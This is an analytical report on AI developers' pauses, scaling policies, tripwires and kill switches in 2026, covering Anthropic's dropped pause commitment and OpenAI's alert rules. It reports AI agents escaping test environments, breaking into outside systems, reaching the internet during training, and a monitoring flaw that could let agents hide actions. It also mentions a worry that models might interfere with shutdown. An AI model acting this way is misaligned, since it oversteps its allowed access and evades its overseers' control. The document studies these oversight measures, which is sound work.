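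Other developers responded less visibly. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model in development had broken into an outside system, and attributed this to a mistake by an independent testing company (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). When Anthropic revealed its pause at the start of September, Nolan described it as only the second leading developer to announce one, after OpenAI, so Meta had not announced a pause by then. Google later confirmed that its Gemini models had entered other companies' systems during tests, and it doesn't seem to have announced a pause either. Either company may have paused work privately. Their 2025 frameworks set thresholds for what models can do, and an unplanned break-in doesn't automatically cross one.

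Only the hold that Amodei announced on 30 November was not a response to an incident or a test result. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific incident or concern prompted the delay. He said it would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Smaller-scale research continued. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had also postponed some launches while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had delayed the full internal use of an advanced model.

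Amodei pointed out that American companies in the industry are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. Investors did not treat it as a disaster, and Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, although index funds were buying them that day. Many investors may already have known about the delay. Tech Trenches found that the prospectus, filed on 26 October, had disclosed a decision to delay pretraining of a new model by more than a month.

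Two of these voluntary holds lasted longer than the Astra pause, which a written rule at least partly required. That counts against the most cynical view of the companies, since managers who looked only at the next quarter's revenue would hardly have given up four months with their best model. It is weaker evidence that precommitment works. In each case the company decided at the time that waiting was worthwhile, and often it also had a commercial reason to wait, because computing power was scarce, the product was unreliable, or a rival might steal the weights. A rule is useful when the company would rather carry on, and the voluntary holds are not evidence of what would happen then.

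Ad hoc pauses are also hard for others to plan around. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who helped found the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival deciding whether to match a pause needs to know beforehand that it will happen and how long it will last.

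### Decisions that stay inside the company

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the companies, which choose when to disclose it. Anthropic disclosed its training pause only after most of the work had resumed. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra promptly. But according to Fortune, evidence emerged in early September that OpenAI had failed to disclose another incident, in which a different group of its AI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki.

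A more serious gap is in the cases where a company decides that a model has not crossed a threshold. The company then does not have to act, and the decision may get only a sentence in a long technical document. Outsiders can more easily record a promise kept when the company decides that a threshold has been crossed, because it announces new safeguards. Suppose that six models cross a threshold, and the company admits this for four of them and acts each time. Outsiders will see a record of four out of four, although the company kept its promise in only four of six cases. The week of doubt over Claude 3.7 Sonnet became widely known because Bloomberg reported it. Anthropic was unusually open about Opus 4.6, but even then readers learned the verdict and the company's unease without being able to repeat the judgment.

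People with access to internal evidence could narrow this gap. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Thezvi considers the commitment excellent but finds that the access has fallen short, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let researchers from the nonprofit METR review internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. That seems very close to the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold for automated research.

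Anthropic's threshold and METR's comparison measure different things. The February 2026 version used progress from 2018 to 2024 as the threshold's baseline, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier, and only on tasks with clear specifications. If Anthropic was already moving at least as fast in 2025 as the field had from 2018 to 2024, a further doubling would put it past the threshold on those tasks. Whether it has passed the threshold for AI capabilities as a whole depends on how much weight the other tasks deserve, and Anthropic makes that judgment.

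## Why did Anthropic drop its commitment to pause?

Anthropic made that judgment on 10 November 2026, when it announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both findings can be true because the later one concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go.

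On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. As a result, by November a finding like this mainly obliged the company to do security research, keep logs and publish reports, whereas a similar finding a year earlier could have obliged it to stop training.

### How the commitment changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safeguards. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", and a merely careless competitor would not have qualified as one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, gives Anthropic's example of a clearly bad actor whose recklessness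 was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and against whom AI would be a useful defense.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it promised to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the danger. The same revision turned one automatic trigger into a checkpoint for more testing.

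The amendment of 14 May 2025, shortly before the ASL-3 protections took effect, removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people Anthropic had to stop from stealing its model weights. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) than from theft. Its staff had disagreed about what the old standard required, and the amendment adopted the less demanding interpretation. According to Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, some believed that even a skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its new limits on outgoing data.

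The February 2026 version removed the language that implied a pause. It also merged two thresholds for automated research by dropping the lower one, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. A model would cross the remaining, higher threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

Anthropic revised this threshold again in April and July. The July revision excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown. For example, if a shortage of computing power would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools brought it back to normal, the tools would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, yet nobody would observe any acceleration. Anthropic decided not to count such cases because the trend might simply continue instead of speeding up. The company admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold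 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The revisions made the threshold easier to cross in one respect. The current wording covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it observes, which allowed the finding in November before any model had qualified. But a threshold that needed two revisions in less than five months would have been a poor trigger for a billion-dollar halt. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic has also warned investors that it did not always notice significant acceleration promptly and may fail to do so again.

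### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky, who had helped METR devise if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for a new policy the next month. Karnofsky (2026) gives his personal reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that a long voluntary pause was never a main goal of such policies. He wanted them to make companies hurry with safeguards, and to give regulators tested practices they could later require of everyone.

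By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the upper thresholds for research and weapons within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once models crossed those thresholds. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that its fifth and highest level of security is "currently not possible", but the standard that Anthropic moved from its commitments to its industry recommendations was roughly RAND's fourth level. That level may be extremely hard to reach, but RAND did not rule it out in that passage.

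Karnofsky's main argument against pausing alone is that rivals would overtake Anthropic. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat its pause as an opportunity, and he doesn't think every rival secretly wants a general slowdown. Without strong evidence of danger, a pause would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and might help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He also argues that a company has more influence when it proposes a slowdown while it is ahead, just as a draw offer is more credible from a chess player who is winning.

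This forecast about long pauses is untested. Short pauses have not had such dire results. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, and both remained among the leaders. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry credited those pauses to an open letter that both companies had endorsed. This suggests that developers sometimes respond to shared pressure, though a few weeks of partial pauses are little evidence of what a year-long pause would do.

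His second argument is that the old policy made it harder to be honest inside the company. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

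Dropping the commitment to pause removes Anthropic's temptation to call the results inconclusive, but the company could also remove it by keeping the commitment and letting an outsider judge the results. Karnofsky worries that an outside reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticize Anthropic unfairly, and that the company would struggle to respond without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends at AI safety organizations and may donate to them in the future. These are good reasons to build up outside review gradually, but they don't make Anthropic a more reliable judge of its own models.

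### The grey zone

In practice, developers pass through what Karnofsky calls a grey zone, in which they can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low but cannot make a convincing case that it is high. A threshold therefore does not mark a clear point where a model becomes dangerous.

His example is biology, where Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to rule out danger. But passing them doesn't show that a model could help a beginner make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more capable models are available before they finish. Nine months after activating its stronger protections, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk those protections addressed was high.

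Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence that moved governments to act. If the grey zone lasts for years, a company that pauses early on will have no persuasive evidence to show them, and Karnofsky expects most people to think it is raising a false alarm. He can imagine situations in which a company would be right to pause alone, but he has little confidence that anyone could describe them accurately in advance.

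The difficulty depends on how much the response burdens the developer. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections in the middle of the grey zone because the burden was manageable, and few people accused it of overreacting. A long halt on the same evidence would be much harder to defend. Karnofsky has shown that the old rule was probably too demanding for the grey zone. It remains unclear whether a less demanding rule, such as a delay of a few weeks whenever a test is inconclusive, would have worked.

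### When a rule demands the wrong thing

Karnofsky also worries that a firm commitment can bind a company to a measure that turns out to be a poor use of effort. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a good bet, but fears that the company neglected routine security that would have helped against many kinds of attack. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry, so it only weakly supports Karnofsky's fear.

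Employees who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, or come to resent safety work in general. A target that seems impossible can also discourage effort. Karnofsky recalls that teams worked toward ASL-3 with urgency and focus, but lost both when Anthropic turned to the next level. They could pursue long shots, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

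He credits the old policy for the ASL-3 work, and thinks Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on biological and chemical weapons without something very like it. Largely because of the policy, researchers prioritized programs that screen requests and answers. Other teams then had to build these programs into the products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests the programs blocked, and get partner companies to run the same checks. Most of these people had other priorities, but a public goal with the leadership's support gave them a reason to cooperate. Anthropic's report on its protections also helped, because anyone who proposed loosening them knew the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

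Karnofsky is unsure whether all this was worth the effort. A critic who commented on his post doubts it, estimating that someone can still jailbreak any model in about ten hours, which is a small delay for somebody building a biological weapon. The critic says they spent only about five hours on the question.

From this record, Karnofsky concludes that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. He thinks most of the pressure came from embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews, not from the prospect of a halt. That is hard to establish, because Anthropic had both a public goal and a possible halt to motivate its ASL-3 work. He concedes that the new goals have a weaker penalty and that nobody yet knows whether they will be as powerful.

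### Was it ever a commitment?

Critics reply that a promise kept only until it becomes difficult to keep was never a commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them makes future cooperation harder. He writes that going back on a promise does harm even when the promise falls short of a hard commitment.

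The critic who commented on Karnofsky's post reports that Anthropic employees said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. The critic had also warned that Anthropic could not protect its models from state hackers and would change the requirement to do so before having to meet it. The critic says that employees dismissed this warning and that it proved correct. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

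He denies ever relying on voluntary pauses. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that in his earlier work on if-then commitments, he always expected the main effect to come through government policy and generally discussed escape clauses. This fairly describes his 2024 primer, but the primer also defined if-then commitments as including delays to development where necessary, so readers who expected Anthropic to delay had understood the definition correctly.

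The escape clause weakens the critics' case. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed it to continue past a threshold if a rival was about to reach the same point with weaker safeguards. With so many developers competing in 2026, it could probably have found such a rival. The promise it withdrew in February was therefore already much weaker than most people believed.

But Anthropic would have had to invoke the clause, which would have obliged it to lobby the government. METR's original advice went further and called for a developer in this position to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Such an announcement would have humiliated a company about to sell shares to the public, so the clause somewhat discouraged backing down. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the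 exception. He decided against it partly because he expected that the announcement would alarm nobody and that rivals would then learn they could scrap their own commitments as soon as those became inconvenient.

Anthropic backed down in February by rewriting the required action. It did so openly, gave its reasons, and made the change before any model had crossed an upper threshold. That counts in favor of its honesty, but the commitment still failed, because a precommitment device has to hold once the company can see the pause approaching, and Anthropic could see it up to two years ahead. Less than nine months after the change, it announced that it had met the new research threshold.

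Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and ended with a more favorable one. They see three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- keep the promise and actually pause, which would have meant falling behind;
- keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted the company to understate how much its own models added to the danger;
- drop it and explain why.

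They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also had less reason to be disappointed than some critics, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A halt would have drawn far more attention than a report admitting that the risks are high. By their count, eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some of them may copy the weaker commitment without the new reports. They add that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Either would be a much smaller sacrifice than a long halt, so outsiders could believe the promise even if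 the penalty for breaking it were much smaller. Anthropic therefore had options besides a promise that outsiders wouldn't believe and a set of nonbinding goals.

The dispute continued in October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety or on principle, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were costly but suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Even the decisions it made voluntarily show only what its current managers would do.

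### Reports, goals and conditional delays

The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced regular risk reports, in which the company must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must acknowledge significant risks even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it considers the risk across the industry high and defends its own work partly by pointing to rivals, it must also describe the competition and what it has done to seek regulation. The escape clause would have forced Anthropic to disclose some of the same information.

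In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its case about misaligned models into eight claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also listed ways the argument could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes, and included a review by Claude. This gives critics much more to examine than a verdict alone would. Karnofsky hopes such reports will also be easier to write honestly, because admitting to a high risk no longer triggers a pause, though this also means the admission no longer guarantees any action.

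An outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one at the research threshold, and the public version omits important information. Because Anthropic based its November finding on future models, that requirement may not apply yet. The company has also already narrowed one of the new safeguards. It first promised to share complete reports with all employees who had regular security clearance, but since July it has promised to share them with at least 200 people.

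The roadmap of public goals is meant to preserve the pressure that Karnofsky valued in the old policy, although missing a goal would embarrass Anthropic without delaying any model. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower them just because it cannot meet them. One goal was to match its bug bounty hunters. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this, but it met the goal early, which fits Karnofsky's idea of an ambitious but achievable target. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October the company added a plan to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

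Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations involving highly capable models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to developing one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only a significant effort to match it.

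### What a shared halt would cost

A promise to halt can be much easier to believe if it applies only when rivals halt too. Suppose that $800 million of the $1,000 million cost of the 60-day halt is business lost to rivals, and the other $200 million is idle staff and computers. If the rivals halt for the same 60 days, the cost falls to $200 million, which is less than the $300 million of harm the company expects to bear if everyone carries on. The company then prefers a shared halt even if nobody would punish it for refusing.

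The company may be unsure whether the others will join. If r is the chance that they do, the expected cost of halting is $1,000 million − r × $800 million, which is at most $300 million only if r is at least 0.875. If r is 0.5, halting costs an expected $600 million, and the company again needs an outside penalty to keep its promise.

There is also a temptation that the simple comparison leaves out. If the rivals halt and the company secretly carries on, it might win $800 million of their business. The results for the company, in millions of dollars, would then be these:

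| | Rivals halt | Rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| **Company halts** | −200 | −1,000 |
| **Company carries on** | +500 | −300 |

Carrying on is better in both columns, although everyone prefers a shared halt to a shared race. The halt can last only if the rivals would resume work as soon as they discovered cheating. Suppose business shifts evenly over the 60 days. A developer whose rivals notice its cheating after 7.5 days gains $100 million in sales but bears the $300 million of harm, which leaves it $200 million worse off, the same as if it had halted. The rivals would therefore have to notice within about a week.

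Karnofsky doubts that companies will coordinate, and cheating is only one reason. A rival whose managers think the danger is exaggerated might put their own expected harm at $50 million. If a shared halt would cost them $200 million, they would refuse it even if they trusted everyone else completely. If Karnofsky is right that such companies are close behind the leaders, a promise that depends on all of them joining will seldom take effect.

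### Could Anthropic check the condition?

Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgment. Karnofsky agrees that it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have. It can be hard even to know what their models can do, especially models that are still in training or that only their own staff use.

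Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic would rarely have such evidence about its American rivals, although Mathur says Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a 60-day halt would use up two-thirds of it, and the promise would lapse once Anthropic no longer believed its remaining lead was significant.

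Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them. If there are four rivals, all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each, its chance of obtaining it about all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. OpenAI's pause in August would not have triggered the promise, because it involved only one competitor and a danger that Anthropic's thresholds do not cover.

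The important change is that a lack of evidence about rivals, which used to favor a halt, now leaves Anthropic free to continue. The 2024 clause, like OpenAI's current one, kept safeguards at the higher level unless the company could point to a careless rival. Under Anthropic's new policy, the promise to delay applies only if there is good evidence that rivals are far behind or careful. The company also has little commercial reason to look hard for evidence that would oblige it to stop.

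Karnofsky defends this arrangement by arguing that the opposite rule could force Anthropic into a very expensive pause that nobody thought wise, just because its rivals were secretive. He suggests that if Anthropic found strong protection against misaligned models, it would publish the evidence or share it privately, and that the condition would be easier to check if rivals did the same. But the policy does not require Anthropic or its rivals to disclose this evidence.

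Anthropic has accepted some delay without any condition about rivals. In October, thezvi read its prospectus as meaning that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later Amodei, who still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", announced the six-week delay to the next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company will also try out a 14-day wait before a significantly more powerful model can help build its successor. At the daily cost of the imaginary halt, 14 days would cost about $233 million. A company that expected to bear $300 million of harm would accept the wait even without a penalty if it prevented at least four-fifths of that harm.

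## Can a tripwire halt work without a fresh decision?

Anthropic's 14-day wait has a fixed length, but it begins only if somebody at the company decides that a model is significantly more powerful than its predecessor. A manager who wants to avoid the delay has a reason to decide otherwise. A tripwire is meant to remove this temptation by making the halt the default.

A tripwire consists of a measurement, a rule for when that measurement requires a halt, and a means of stopping the work. In the automatic budget cuts of 1985, these were a deficit forecast, a dollar limit and a presidential order. For a training run, they might be a test score, a maximum score and software that stops the run.

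A tripwire's test, its maximum score and its means of stopping work all depend on human judgment. Staff choose the test and decide how hard to try to bring out the model's abilities, and a half-hearted attempt will produce a reassuring score. Someone sets the maximum, and when a result looks odd, someone decides whether the model or the test is at fault. If the means of stopping breaks down, a person has to stop the work by hand.

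A tripwire that works as intended removes the decision to stop, but someone must still decide when to restart. This is still worthwhile because, without a tripwire, work can continue past a warning if nobody speaks up. To restart work, someone has to give an order, and colleagues can ask that person for reasons.

Arrangements for halting differ mainly in what happens when nobody responds to the alarm:

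| Arrangement | If nobody responds | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic halt | The work stops at once | Decide when to restart it |
| Halt by default | The work stops at a deadline | Prevent the halt by showing that the alarm is false |
| Duty to halt | The work continues | Stop it, unless the alarm proves false |
| Plain alarm | The work continues | Stop it or not, as they see fit |

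US Senator John Kennedy has compared a proposed AI kill switch to the cord that ties a jet-ski rider's wrist to the engine cutoff, according to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026). If the rider falls off, the engine stops without anyone deciding to stop it. Anthropic has built a fully automatic halt on a small scale. Fortune reports that when a model seems to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment, the company's software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

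### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most serious alerts, which indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The safety, security and research teams receive each alert. If they cannot prove conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and every use of Astra with tools.

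An inconclusive result leads to a pause, so the burden of proof rightly falls on those who want to continue. The teams on duty make the choice, and they have less reason than the chief executive to think about the next quarter's revenue, though the research team may still want its run to finish.

OpenAI's wording in August amounted to a duty for people to halt a run, which is weaker than the automatic pause Fortune described. The 30 minutes they have to do so start only when the alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a concern. A run could therefore continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone followed the rule.

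When OpenAI replayed July's Hugging Face incident with its new safeguards, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today. A response that took an hour would therefore have been soon enough. But OpenAI built those safeguards with that incident in mind, so the replay is weak evidence about how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

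### The halt of September 2026

The first serious test came on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training gained access to the internet. According to Infobae's timeline, the model first made outside contact at 9:50, the most serious kind of alert followed 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw it at 10:05. Under the 30-minute rule, staff had until about 10:32 to show that the alarm was false. They stopped the run at 12:34, two hours late.

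By then OpenAI also expected such a run to stop automatically, but this one didn't. The failure caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped the run, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A reviewer who trusts the automatic stop may assume that a run still going is allowed to continue, and may react more slowly than someone who knows that stopping it depends on them.

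The delay did little damage, and OpenAI rated the incident much less serious than earlier ones. OpenAI still abandoned the model involved, even though the training already penalized what the model had done. By 25 September it had also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

This larger halt was a fresh decision. OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" on it, and did not say that a rule required it. OpenAI explained that its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A failure of the first assumption would make a good trigger, because two strangers could easily agree on whether a model had reached the internet.

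Ending the halt was also a matter of judgment. In a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could tell when that condition was met. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. It expected to have to "hit pause" again.

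Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count as 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September, when only the affected run stopped. The wider halt seems to have lasted about six days. At the daily cost of the imaginary 60-day halt, six days would cost $100 million. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that the halt put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it acted without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards.

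### Repairing the rule and the switch

OpenAI published guidelines for training runs at the end of September. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, they call for a run to pause automatically if nobody confirms a high-priority alert in time. If confirming an alert only means acknowledging it, the rule would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer acknowledged that alert within minutes. To stop such a run, the pause would have to take effect unless someone had shown the alarm to be false.

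The guidelines also call for several senior managers to review the safety case before a run starts, each with the power to veto it. Performance reviews should hold the managers in charge of the run accountable for the response to any incident. That gives them a modest personal reason not to ignore an alarm, though the company still decides how much the response counts.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can cut a research job off from the model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Every job needs a current authorization, and if Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests. A breakdown should therefore stop the work, unlike the failure in September, which let it continue.

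CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* emphasizes that the 35 seconds begin only once a person or a program has decided to intervene. Much of the delay in September seems to have come from confusion about whether to stop, which a faster switch would not have shortened. Monitoring software can send the instruction without a person, which would make the halt fully automatic. According to CIOL, OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

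A tripwire also can't halt work if monitoring misses the behavior that should trigger it. METR and the research group Redwood Research reported in October that a review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

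### Why companies keep a person in the loop

Dangerous runs are rare, and detectors make mistakes. Suppose a company carries out 10,000 runs, of which 5 are really dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. The expected number of alarms is

0.90 × 5 + 0.01 × 9,995 = 4.5 + 99.95 ≈ 104

Only 4 or 5 of the 104 alarms are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 96% of the time, so reviewers can fall into the dangerous habit of doing so.

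Whether the company should halt at every alarm depends on the cost of halting. Let s be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a halt prevents if it is, and C the cost of the halt. Halting automatically is worthwhile if

s × H > C

Here s is about 0.043, so H must be more than 23 times C for a halt to be worth its cost. If stopping one run for a day costs $100,000, a real danger would have to do more than about $2.3 million of harm. For the 60-day halt, which costs $1 billion, the harm would have to exceed $23 billion. A company that counts only its own losses would seldom estimate the harm to be that high.

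This explains why Anthropic can let software end a single task, while no leading developer is known to let software shut down its whole training program. The jet-ski comparison is flawed for the same reason. The cord almost never comes loose unless the rider has fallen, and a false alarm delays the rider by a few seconds.

Human review prevents many of the needless halts. If reviewers recognize 95% of the false alarms but wrongly dismiss 10% of the real ones, the company halts needlessly about 5 times instead of 100, but misses one more danger in roughly every 22,000 runs. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad the missed danger is.

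Review also takes time, and a model that can do its damage in ten minutes will have finished before a 30-minute deadline. Infobae describes a choice between a brake that also reacts to false alarms and a brake that waits however long a person takes to decide. Engineers can avoid much of this problem if they can pause a run and resume it without losing work. Software can then stop the run immediately, and reviewers can release it once they have shown that the alarm is false. With 100 false alarms and half an hour to clear each, the company would lose 50 hours of running time across all 10,000 runs. That small loss seems acceptable, as long as the reviewers don't start releasing runs without checking the alarms.

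A better detector would also help. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave about 14 alarms, nearly a third of them real. But a company can hardly measure how well its detector catches dangers that have rarely or never happened, so it has to test the detector on staged ones.

### How a trigger became a checkpoint

A false alarm about a model's abilities can waste much more work than one about a single run, because it may commit the company to months of building safeguards. In its first policy, Anthropic accepted that risk for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. The stronger ASL-3 safeguards became mandatory if a model showed early signs of this ability, which Anthropic defined in advance as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks.

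In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" tied to software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, the company would study the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but reaching it would not by itself make those safeguards mandatory. Anthropic also stopped naming the decisive tests in advance.

Anthropic saw this degree of autonomy as a step toward more dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research, which got its own threshold. It also found fixed tests too rigid. During the first year, it had already replaced the autonomy tasks in the policy with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. Anthropic still held this view of tests in July 2026, when it wrote that it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would settle whether a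 model had crossed a threshold.

These are good reasons to replace a bad test, but not to do without a fixed one. Anthropic could have named a new test and score before each model began training and promised not to change them until that model was finished. The trigger would then have kept up with the science, and the response would still have been settled before the results came in. Under the 2023 rule, a score above 50% required stronger safeguards even if managers thought the fear exaggerated, whereas after the change someone first had to persuade them that the safeguards were needed.

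A false alarm would not have been ruinous either. The trigger was tied to the same ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic adopted in 2025 without a known halt, though only after preparing for them.

Anthropic's current policy suggests a possible compromise but doesn't yet commit to it. It says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, which would trigger less demanding versions of the planned measures. The false-alarm calculation supports this, because a company can tolerate more false alarms when the response is less demanding.

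### Chips that need a license to keep running

A company that owns its tripwire can reset it, so some researchers want to build the halting mechanism into the chips that train AI models and give someone else control of it. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described one version, called offline licensing. Each chip would do a limited amount of computing and then stop working properly until it received a new license, signed with a digital key that only the issuer held. The issuer could halt the developer by withholding the next license.

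OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has also called for kill switches in hardware, but to keep models from interfering with a shutdown. In a speech covered in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho argued that safety software is built on the assumption that engineers can always shut a model down, and that a capable model might interfere with that. His switch would make it harder for a model to prevent a halt, but it would not make the company order one.

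A shorter license lets the issuer halt a chip sooner but makes accidental stops more likely. With a 30-day license, a chip could run for up to 30 days after the issuer decided to halt it, and for 15 on average. A one-day license would cut the delay to at most a day but would need 365 renewals a year. If each renewal had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by accident, the chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year would be about 31%, compared with about 1% for monthly renewals. A grace period would reduce wrongful stops but bring back some of the delay.

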